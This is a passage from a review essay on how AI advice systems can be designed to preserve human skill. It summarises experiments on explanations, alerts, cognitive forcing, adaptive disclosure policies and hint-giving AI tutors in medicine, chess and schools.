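# Designing AI advice to preserve human skill: what to show, what to hold back, and what it costs

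## What a designer can show, delay or hold back, and how skill is measured

People increasingly use AI advice in skilled work such as diagnosing patients, solving equations at school and finding bugs in software. Designers of these systems decide how much of the AI's output a person sees, and when. That choice affects the quality of the immediate answer and how much thinking the person does to reach it, and so how well they will manage when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Most research on AI-assisted decisions has looked at the immediate answer. A smaller group of researchers, in human–computer interaction, education and medicine, studies how design affects people's own skills.

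Suppose a clinician is examining a two-year-old with a cough and is about to record a common cold. An AI system processes the notes as the clinician types, and its model ranks pneumonia first. The screen could show "probable pneumonia, give amoxicillin" straight away. It could show the same words only after the clinician has entered a diagnosis. It could show that 48 breaths a minute is fast for a child of that age and leave the clinician to work out what follows, or it could put up a question about which signs separate a cold from something worse. It could also stay blank unless the clinician tried to send the child home untreated. The model and its estimate are the same in every version. What differs is the disclosure policy, meaning the rule for what the AI shows, when, in which cases and at whose request. ("Disclosure" here means showing a person what the AI recommends or estimates. It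 has nothing to do with telling patients or teachers that someone used AI.)

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task while the AI's advice is available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it without the AI, and is the measure of skill used here. High assisted performance does not guarantee high unaided performance. In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) quotes the information scientist Kevin Crowston on a "very odd disconnect between performance and learning", in which people perform at a high level because they are "borrowing skills from the AI" but do not develop those skills themselves.

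### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and following bad advice

Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had, after assistance has replaced practice. For example, after months of working with software that marks suspicious growths, an endoscopist might miss more of them without it than they did before they started using it. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from upskilling inhibition, where the skill never forms. A trainee who has only read scans alongside an AI's diagnosis may work for years without ever drawing up a list of possible diagnoses alone.

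Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, calls this failure never-skilling and argues that it can happen to senior people too. A consultant with thirty years' experience is close to a novice when a patient has a rare condition, and may well want the AI's help most with that patient. A single test without the AI may not distinguish forgetting from never having learnt, since a person can fail it for either reason. Greengrass expects relearning to show the difference, because a forgotten skill should come back quickly. Greengrass also lists mis-skilling, in which a person learns the AI's mistakes as if they were correct.

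Overreliance means following AI advice when the advice is wrong or when the person would have done better alone. It can happen even when the person's skill is fully intact. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. The cause is often automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Automation bias can also lead a clinician to miss a problem because no alert appeared. People can make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls reliance "appropriate" only when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone who always follows an accurate system will score well but may lack this ability.

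An experimenter can measure overreliance while people are using the AI, by counting how often they follow its wrong advice, but can measure loss of skill only when they work without it. The two are connected. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a possible loop in which people who leave their thinking to an AI become worse at judging how far to trust it.

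### Four design choices

The designer first decides what kind of content to show. A recommendation is what the AI advises the user to decide or do. An explanation gives reasons or evidence, an alert marks something as needing attention, and a hint supplies part of the way to an answer. Designers usually show a recommendation and an explanation together, but they can separate them. In a task from *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2026), people choose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. If that person has osteoporosis, the explanation might be that swimming suits the condition because it is low-impact. A user who sees this explanation without the recommendation still has to work out which set to choose.

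Explanations carry their own risk, because they can be true but irrelevant. In the same task, when the AI recommends the wrong set, it correctly explains that running allows the highest intensity, but the person wanted to become more flexible.

In medicine, *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* similarly distinguishes descriptive support, such as highlighting a region of an image or measuring a change over time, from diagnostic support, which gives a preliminary diagnosis or a treatment recommendation. In *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025) arrange such options on a scale of automation. At one end, the AI only asks questions that prompt reflection. Further along, it presents evidence for and against several options without picking one, then it recommends while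 a human supervises, and at the other end it decides alone. They think designers often automate a person's analysis when they only meant to support it.

Designers can choose when advice appears as well as what it contains. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish advice shown with the problem from advice shown after the person has made an independent decision, which they may then revise. The system can also make the person wait for advice. Requiring an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes a person think before seeing or accepting advice. Greengrass proposes using it in diagnosis, where the clinician would name provisional alternatives before the AI's output appears. A tutoring program can use progressive disclosure, giving hints or partial steps first and fuller answers later.

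Holmberg and colleagues point out a weakness in asking for the person's judgement first, which is that the person and the AI still analyse the case separately. A clinician who has already written "cold" is anchored to that answer, and has to reason backwards from the AI's conclusion to make sense of it.

The designer also chooses which cases get advice. Buçinca and colleagues suggest withholding it where the AI is uncertain. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* examines *conditional advice*, in which a person judges whether two photographs show the same face and sees the AI's answer only if it contradicts that judgement. One example in clinical use is AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how the model reviews every visit in the background and returns a green, yellow or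 red signal. Green means the model found no concerns. Red interrupts the clinician and is used when harm is likely or could be severe.

Selective systems like these always give the user some information. A user who knows the rule can take a blank screen to mean agreement, and a green tick makes the agreement explicit. Greengrass warns clinicians not to treat a missing alert as evidence that a disease is absent.

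The remaining choice is whether the system determines when advice appears or the user asks for it. Help on request lets people work alone, but it depends on their judging correctly when they need help, which, as Steyvers and Kumar note, involves weighing their own expertise against the AI's. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) counts on-demand advice among the cognitive forcing designs because the person at least has to decide to ask. Users who don't control what advice appears can still control the decision. AI Consult interrupts clinicians without being asked, but they still decide what to do about the child.

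### Why an early answer can remove the practice

The case for holding anything back rests on the distinction psychologists draw between performance and learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what an instructor can observe during practice, and learning as relatively permanent changes that survive a period of disuse and carry over to new situations. For example, a swimmer with an hour a day to practice three strokes can spend twenty minutes on each in turn, or ten minutes on each and then repeat the cycle. Practicing each stroke in one block tends to bring faster gains during the session, but the gains from spaced practice tend to last better. More generally, Soderstrom and Bjork write that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

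Teachers call useful difficulty "productive struggle", meaning an effortful attempt at something within the learner's reach. The effort has to go into work that builds skill. Greengrass would remove duplicated information and needless form-filling, which teach a clinician nothing, but keep the work of generating diagnoses and telling them apart. Learners also need feedback, and Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, stress that people learn well when it is accurate and prompt, and poorly when it is noisy or late. The clinician who sends the coughing child home and never hears what happened may learn little from the case, with or without an AI.

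Showing an answer at the start can keep clinicians from attempting the diagnosis themselves. If "probable pneumonia" is on the screen before the examination is over, the clinician doesn't need to recall what counts as fast breathing at age two, or to weigh one diagnosis against another. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, handing to a tool the thinking a person would otherwise do. Effort crowd-out is the resulting drop in a person's own effort when informative advice is shown. Neither has to harm the child, who still gets the right drug. The clinician loses one round of practice, which hardly matters once, but the same loss can recur with every patient because the system shows an answer each time.

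Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a version of this problem in industrial plants and flight decks, where operators' job had become watching an automatic system and taking over when it failed. Skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be an inexperienced one when they take over. Because this usually happens when something has gone wrong with the process, it calls for more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators. She also suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills operators had acquired under manual control, which their successors could not be expected to have.

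Most of the paper is about machines that act, but Bainbridge also applied the point to machines that advise. An operator who follows advice, she wrote, responds more slowly than one who can work out the sequence of actions unaided, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also wondered whether a display could present information so clearly that operators would take it in without thinking and learn little about the plant. She recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practise on a simulator. The argument applies only where people will sometimes have to work without the machine or judge its output. Whether a skill is worth preserving once the AI is reliably better at the task is a separate dispute.

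### Testing a design before, during and after access

To measure how a design affects skill, researchers first test everyone without the AI. They then randomly assign people to practise with the AI under that design or in a control group without it, and measure their performance as they practise. Finally, they test everyone again without the AI, on new problems. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) follows this three-phase pattern with logic puzzles, and varies how costly it is to ask the AI for help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) uses arithmetic and reading comprehension, and compares people who have lost access to the AI with people who never used it, measuring how well they perform and how often they give up.

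Scores from the middle phase can mislead because they measure the person and the AI together. If the AI is right nine times in ten, a novice who copies every recommendation will score about 90 percent. A colleague who works through each case and sometimes wrongly overrules the AI may score 85. Anyone looking only at those scores would prefer the design that encourages copying, and would not know how well either person could do without the AI.

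The control group is needed because people usually improve at a new task just by doing it. Those with the AI may score higher at the end than at the beginning and still have learnt less than they would have without it. What counts as success also depends on the comparison. Pupils whose AI tutor gives hints may do better than pupils whose tutor hands out answers, but no better than pupils with no AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) distinguishes reducing the offloading of answers, which may help to preserve learning, from the harder goal of raising later unaided performance above that of people who never had the AI.

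Few experiments on AI advice have been designed to detect any of this. Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 studies that compared humans, AI and the two combined, and found that the typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice trials and no feedback on participants' answers. Such a study can measure accuracy with the AI but provides little evidence about learning. Even a full three-phase test, if it lasts only minutes, can show that people failed to learn a new kind of puzzle but not how five years of assistance affect an expert. Greengrass therefore proposes assessing clinicians periodically with the AI off, and keeping the developmental records out of appraisal and discipline, because doctors will stop recording their doubts if they expect a manager to read them.

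A designer is left trading off skill, accuracy now and uptake, which is whether people choose to use a tool, keep using it and act on its advice. Buçinca and colleagues write the trade between accuracy and skill as a formula. Their system chooses, for each decision, among no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, and help on request, and it earns a reward

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\,p_t + \lambda\,d_t$$

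where $p_t$ records whether the person's answer to the current question is correct and $d_t$ whether the person later answers a related test question correctly without the AI. With the weight $\lambda$ at 0 the system pursues accuracy alone, and at 1 it pursues learning alone. Someone has to pick the value in between, and a hospital and a school would presumably pick different ones. The two terms are also unequally easy to observe. Accuracy is available after every decision for which someone knows the right answer, whereas learning requires a separate test, which a busy organisation may never run.

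The formula does not account for whether people will choose to use the AI. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that people's sense of control over a decision affects their willingness to rely on an AI, so a design that withholds advice could make people less willing to use it, or more willing because it leaves them more of the work. The risk that they will stop using it is greatest when an alternative is easy to reach. For example, a pupil whose tutoring program requires an attempt before each hint can paste the question into a general-purpose chatbot instead.

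## Explanations and alerts without a recommendation: meal choices and chess moves

A clinician who reads that 48 breaths a minute is fast for a two-year-old has evidence but still has to make the diagnosis. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested whether leaving that step to people affects what they learn. Later designs that show an explanation without a recommendation build on their result.

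They took the idea from research on navigation. An earlier team had compared two map displays. Both showed users where they were, and one also had arrows for every turn. People found their way equally well with either, but those without the arrows learnt more about the area.

### Three ways to advise on a meal

Participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Everyone answered three questions on each of eight such facts, with all the questions in random order. The first question on a fact came without help and measured what the person already knew. The second came with whichever kind of support Gajos and Mamykina were testing. The third came without help again and showed whether the person had learnt the fact.

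Gajos and Mamykina expressed improvement as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$c = \frac{\text{later score} - \text{first score}}{1 - \text{first score}}$$

Someone who goes from 60 percent right to 80 percent has a gain of 0.5. If the score fell, they divided the drop by the first score instead. They calculated the gain in assisted performance using the score on the second question as the later score, and the gain in unaided performance using the score on the third.

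Each experiment compared one AI design with two conditions without AI, and each participant answered some questions under all three. In the first condition without AI, participants chose a meal and then found out only whether they were right. In the second, they also got a one-line explanation, a method that had taught people nutrition facts in earlier research. The AI advice came from a simulated "Meal Assistant" that was always right, although participants were told it was usually but not always right.

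| Advice shown | People | Gain with the advice | Gain afterwards, unaided | Unaided gain after feedback only | Unaided gain after feedback and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three designs improved people's immediate choices at least twice as much as either condition without AI. Only the third taught them more than feedback alone did. In the first experiment, the AI gave the same explanation as the feedback condition, but people learnt significantly less from it when it came with a recommendation.

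Gajos and Mamykina had expected the second design, a form of cognitive forcing, to work. People's first answers were no better than without AI. They improved their answers after seeing the recommendation, but on the third question they had gained no more than after feedback alone.

With the explanation alone, the gain in learning over bare feedback was significant but modest (r = 0.23, where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium). Gajos and Mamykina never compared the three designs in a single experiment. Most people in the third experiment were paid online workers, whereas the first two had drawn mostly on unpaid volunteers, so the difference in results between designs might have come from who took part. However, when they repeated the third experiment with 300 new people, all volunteers, they found the same pattern, with effects of similar size.

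### Why the bare explanation taught people more

Gajos and Mamykina propose that a person who sees which meal to choose can act on that and ignore the rest, whereas a person who reads only that avocados are a significant source of fat has to find the avocado and connect it to the question. This is plausible, but they inferred the extra thinking from participants' learning rather than measuring it directly.

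The study's own data also show that having to infer the answer cannot fully explain the differences in learning. People who answered on their own and then read "Not quite" with an explanation learnt as much as people who got only the explanation. With only two meals to choose from, "Not quite" gave away the answer, so they had nothing left to infer. People in the own-answer-first design saw nearly the same information at nearly the same moment but learnt nothing extra from it.

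Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own answer more closely than optional advice. This seems more likely than their other suggestion, that people may have trusted an explanation more when it did not come from an AI, because people in the third experiment learned just as much from the AI's explanation. If people do read feedback more closely, telling them promptly whether they were right could protect learning about as well as hiding the recommendation, at least in work where someone knows the right answer.

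The conditions also favoured the explanation-only design. Each explanation mentioned only the fact that separated the two meals, and an arrow on the screen pointed to it, so participants had little left to work out. With a doctor choosing among a dozen drugs, however, an AI would have to guess which alternatives the doctor had in mind before it could give the relevant contrast. The test was also narrow, because the third question was about the same fact as the second. The typical paid participant finished the whole session in about six minutes, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone remembered that fact a week later.

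Because the Meal Assistant never erred, Gajos and Mamykina could not test how an explanation alone affects people when the AI is wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using the exercise-choice task, in which a mistaken AI gives a true but irrelevant reason for the worse set of exercises. They split people by need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People low in it learnt more from explanations alone than from recommendations with explanations, but they also made more errors by following the AI. Perhaps a wrong conclusion feels like their own when they have had to work it out from the explanation.

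The evidence for learning in that experiment is weak. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and a comparison across all six conditions found no overall effect on learning. People high in need for cognition showed no clear benefit, whereas in the nutrition experiments they learnt more from explanations alone than other people did (0.39 against 0.26), so it is unclear who gains most from this design. Some novices reading medical images have also learnt from AI estimates alone, as a later section describes, so a recommendation does not always prevent learning.

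### Showing the best move or only flagging the moment

An alert reveals even less than an explanation. For the child with the cough, it might be a message to look again, with no reason given. Chess is convenient for testing such alerts because programs play far better than people and can grade every move. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe such an experiment in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* About 300 players from 55 countries took part, from amateurs to professionals, including 36 with official master titles.

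Chess players played full games under three conditions. In some games, the program gave what the researchers call an action signal, showing the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it gave an attention signal, marking the same kind of moment as critical but suggesting no move. In the rest, the players had no help.

Players chose better moves at the critical moment with either signal, but they improved more with an action signal, which showed them the move, than with an attention signal, which alerted them without recommending one. After an action signal, players made more mistakes on the following moves and took longer over them, whereas they played those moves better after an attention signal. Both kinds of help were still better than none.

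Alerts worked best for strong players, who got over 70 percent of the benefit that action signals gave them. Weaker players got less, as one would expect, since a beginner who is alerted that there is something to find may not be able to find it.

Poulidis and colleagues think the action signals reduced players' effort, which would be a case of effort crowd-out. Players moved quickly when the program recommended a move, and one participant said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

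The later decline has another possible explanation. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) point out that a strong program's best move assumes equally good moves afterwards, which a human may fail to find. Suppose the program gives up a knight for an attack that works only if the next four moves are exact. A player could think as hard as ever and still miss one of them. Poulidis and colleagues call the decline the "uncharted waters" effect, a name that fits this explanation at least as well as theirs.

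The two explanations call for different designs. If the problem is lost effort, the designer should hold the move back, but if it is an unfamiliar position, the designer could keep recommending moves and choose ones the player knows how to follow up. A study could separate the explanations by looking at cases where the player would have found the recommended move anyway, because the resulting position would be no less familiar than usual. The INSEAD Knowledge article doesn't make this comparison, and apart from the 70 percent figure, it gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

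The experiment also measured play later in the same game, which is not the same as skill, because a player who stops calculating for ten moves has not necessarily become worse at chess. Testing whether alerts build skill requires a longer study, such as the twelve-week chess course in *Research platform overview*, which a later section covers.

### Making people think first, and how they rate it

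Designs that hold advice back require more effort from people, who may not welcome it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) measured both the benefit of such designs and how people reacted to them. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

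Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, sometimes with a note on how confident the AI was. Others used one of three forms of cognitive forcing: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. Another group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, people without AI picked the right ingredient to remove 49 percent of the time. Those who saw the AI's suggestion at once did so only 8 percent of the time, and forcing raised this to 27 percent. Forcing also reduced overreliance, lowering the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient from 64 to 48 percent, but people would still have done much better on these questions without AI.

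Forcing made no difference to accuracy across all questions, with people finding the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without. They did better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without. They seem to have become more sceptical in general, and only partly better at telling good advice from bad.

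Buçinca and colleagues did not test learning in this experiment. One of their forcing designs had people answer first and revise later, and that same design taught people nothing extra in the nutrition experiments. So a design can make people less likely to follow bad advice without improving what they can do alone.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also reported slightly less trust in them and slightly less desire to use them often, but these two differences were not significant across the whole sample. Both differences were significant among people high in need for cognition, whose trust averaged 3.56 out of 5 with forcing and 3.89 without it. Trust among people low in need for cognition averaged 3.93 either way.

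People high in need for cognition liked forcing less than others did, but it helped them somewhat more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent. Among the rest, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not a significant change. On the easier part of the task, finding the ingredient to remove, both groups improved by a similar amount.

A rating given after a quarter of an hour is weak evidence of whether people will keep using a tool, and clicks are somewhat better evidence. When Buçinca and colleagues offered help on request in the 2024 study, people high in need for cognition opened it 52 percent of the time and people low in it only 21 percent, so the second group usually went without advice. The study also found no sign that people who learnt more enjoyed the task less, so good design may avoid some of the unpopularity.

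More recent work offers less support for forcing when the AI's output is longer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, some participants had to name an assumption behind a step in the plan, others had to say what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, and a third group had to do both. A control group only had to click to proceed.

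Participants who named assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than those who imagined a step failing but not significantly fewer than the control group. But after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, those who named assumptions had lower odds of an accurate judgement than the control group. Participants thought the questions about a failing step were more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

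### Letting a program choose the form of advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos suggested saving forcing for the decisions where it would help most. In the 2024 study, Buçinca and colleagues went further and trained a program to choose which form of advice to give, using the reward formula quoted in the previous section. They first recorded the decisions of 142 people who received, roughly at random, one of the four options listed with that formula, which include no help.

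The program sorted each decision into one of 64 situations, according to the person's need for cognition, their knowledge so far, the kind of fact involved and whether the AI was right. For every situation $s$ and form of help $a$, it kept an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward to expect, and corrected it after each recorded decision:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

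Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the person's next situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of each correction and $\gamma$ sets how much future rewards count. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0 for the accuracy policy ($\lambda = 0$), so that $Q$ estimates only the chance of a right answer now. They set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for the learning policy ($\lambda = 1$). The finished disclosure policy gives whichever form of help has the highest estimate in the current situation.

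They tested the policies on 316 new people and then on another 964. In both experiments, people were more accurate under the accuracy policy than when they always saw a recommendation with an explanation. In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition reached 77 percent accuracy, above the AI's 73 percent.

The researchers told the program which questions the AI got wrong, and the program often withheld help on those questions. A deployed system would have only an estimate of its own uncertainty, so it would presumably catch fewer of its mistakes.

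Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learnt more under the learning policy than under the accuracy policy, but no more than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation. In the second, learning did not differ significantly between the policies for either group. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the second experiment gave people too little chance to learn, because it had 15 practice questions and the first had 21. The explanations also taught facts about exercises but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences, which the task required. None of the four forms of help reliably improved learning, so the program had no reliably effective option to choose.

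The learning policy withheld help less often than the accuracy policy did. Buçinca and colleagues take this to mean that any information was better for learning than none. The explanations were true even when the recommendations were wrong, so people could still learn a correct fact from them.

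## Hints instead of answers: AI tutors in schools and universities

The experiments on meals and exercise plans lasted minutes, and each question turned on a single fact. School mathematics is a harder test, because pupils have to learn a method and apply it to a new problem. Graded work also gives them a reason to want the answer whether or not they understand it. Many AI tutors therefore give hints instead of answers. (England's official standards for AI in schools and the study modes of general chatbots follow the same approach, as later sections describe.)

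### A plain chatbot and a hint-giving tutor in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) compared a tutor of this kind with an ordinary chatbot at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics.

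Each session began with the teacher reviewing a topic, such as combinatorics, at the board. Pupils worked through practice problems that their teachers had written, then sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

The researchers varied only how pupils practised. Some classes had their textbook and notes. Others also had laptops with "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its prompt, a set of instructions that pupils did not see, contained the current problem and told the model to act as a tutor. The remaining classes had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model and window with a longer prompt. That prompt contained one or more correct solutions to the problem, along with teachers' notes on common mistakes and how to respond to them. It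 also told the model to give hints without giving away the answer.

The table shows average scores out of 100. The scores for the two AI groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Practice with | Practice score (assisted for the AI groups) | Exam score (unaided) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

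GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than pupils who had used textbooks without AI. The GPT Tutor pupils did about as well as the textbook group.

The hint design prevented a loss but did not improve on ordinary textbook practice. Pupils who scored 64 in practice with the tutor's help did no better on the exam than pupils who scored 28 in practice with a textbook. The margin of error runs from about three points below the textbook group to two points above it, so a large benefit is unlikely. The exam came straight after the practice, so we don't know how the groups would have compared a month later.

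Bastani and colleagues found that pupils who had used GPT Base did not think they had learnt less, and that those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have otherwise. A school choosing between the two tools could not have learnt from pupils' own reports that GPT Base had harmed their learning or that GPT Tutor had not improved their exam results.

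### Correct content or withheld answers

Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had the teachers' solutions to work from. The solutions were important because GPT-4 was poor at these problems. Bastani and colleagues sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and only 51 percent of its replies were correct. A tutor that gave hints without the solutions would presumably have misled pupils fairly often too.

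GPT Tutor seems to have done so much better than GPT Base during practice because its content was correct. On problems that GPT Base always solved, the researchers estimate its benefit at 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's 34. On problems where GPT Base's reasoning was always wrong, the same estimates imply that pupils would have done better without AI.

The chatbot's mistakes are a less likely explanation for the exam results. If wrong answers had taught pupils wrong methods, the GPT Base group should have lost most on exam questions whose practice versions the chatbot got wrong. The loss was almost the same whether or not the chatbot's reasoning had been faulty, although arithmetic errors may have made it somewhat larger. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch" and did less of the thinking themselves, which would be effort crowd-out.

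I think that is the likelier explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect.

After the researchers account for the chatbot's errors, the remaining loss is 3.5 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A cleaner test would need a fourth group whose chatbot had the teachers' solutions and gave them on request.

Newer models answer school mathematics problems correctly far more often than GPT-4 did. A plain chatbot would now probably raise practice scores about as much as GPT Tutor did, and pupils would have even less reason to work the problems out themselves.

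Withholding AI help does not always benefit students, however. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, had 334 university students prepare for an exam that carried a reward. Some had only textbook material, some could use an AI tutor throughout, and some could use it only after a period of reading alone. Access to the tutor raised test scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 59th percentile. Students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read first.

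The results may differ from those in Turkey because the students had different incentives to copy. The Turkish pupils' practice answers counted towards their grades, so they could benefit from copying the chatbot's answers without learning anything. Students preparing for a rewarded exam have more reason to ask for explanations. The restriction also worked differently, delaying all help, whereas GPT Tutor offered hints from the start.

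### A tutor that pupils seldom asked

In the Turkish sessions, a teacher and another staff member made sure pupils used no other websites. Ordinary lessons rarely have that much supervision, and pupils may ignore a tutor that withholds the answer.

In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, an AI tutor that replies with hints and questions instead of answers. The study ran for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils were behind in mathematics and already attended daily remedial sessions in small groups. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, the online practice program that includes Khanmigo.

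The other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included practice software without an AI tutor. The trial compares one program, including its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with a mixture of teaching and other programs, so it cannot isolate what Khanmigo added.

Pupils practised on Khan Academy for about 30 minutes a week but made little use of its AI tutor, Khanmigo. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 pupils' messages to records of their exercises. Although 96 percent had messaged Khanmigo at least once, the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. When pupils got something wrong in an exercise, they turned to it just 17 percent of the time.

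Most of the messages took little thought. About 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Oreopoulos and Low point out that bare answers may be a natural response to a tutor that asks questions. Other pupils wanted the solution, including one who argued that there was no point in trying again after getting the problem wrong.

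Pupils in the Khan Academy grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, or about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year. There was no detectable effect in the first year and an effect of 0.08 in the second. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises the larger implied effect of taking part for a full year, 0.14, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Oreopoulos and Low calculated this figure to allow for pupils who left the remedial sessions during the trial. It will be too high if those pupils kept some of the benefit after leaving.

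The AI tutor may have contributed little to any of these gains. Pupils gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found similar gains, 0.005 on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it most efficiently. Pupils who mastered more exercises improved more, but after the researchers controlled for exercises mastered, pupils who chatted more with Khanmigo did not.

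Khan Academy made its tutor easier to reach in January 2026 by opening the chat window automatically, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students don't use it that way". Use was even lower in a Stanford study of another AI tutoring program, described by LA School Report. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, when they should have done two 30-minute sessions.

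### Lessons built around the AI in Sierra Leone

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with much higher use. Google and the research organisation Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a study mode in the Gemini chatbot, with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, they randomly assigned half the mathematics classes to use it in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes kept their standard lessons.

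The teacher opened each Gemini lesson by setting out its aims. Pupils then worked in pairs on one device, one typing and the other taking notes, before the teacher led a class discussion and summed up. Teachers wrote the opening prompts in advance. The researchers had limited the pupils' accounts to Guided Learning, and a monitor at each school charged the devices and dealt with technical problems.

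Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 the researchers had asked for, and 69 percent of pupils reached 12 hours. Gemini gave direct solutions in only 2.1 percent of its messages and asked guiding questions in 76 percent. Few pupils mainly wanted answers, and that goal accounted for 5 percent of the conversations by volume.

The Gemini classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, but it hired an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and run the tests. The firm scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini.

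The result reflects the whole lesson as much as the chatbot. The trial asked only the Gemini classes to work in pairs on prepared questions and then discuss what they had found. Teachers in both groups had received the same training, so training alone cannot explain the difference. But a third group with the same lesson plan and a textbook in place of Gemini would have shown how much the AI contributed, and a fourth with an ordinary chatbot would have shown whether the hints mattered.

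### A university assistant that gave answers by default

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, reports a result in the opposite direction at the University of Maryland. The trial ran in autumn 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors, in subjects from English to biology. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose half of them to add an AI study assistant to their course websites.

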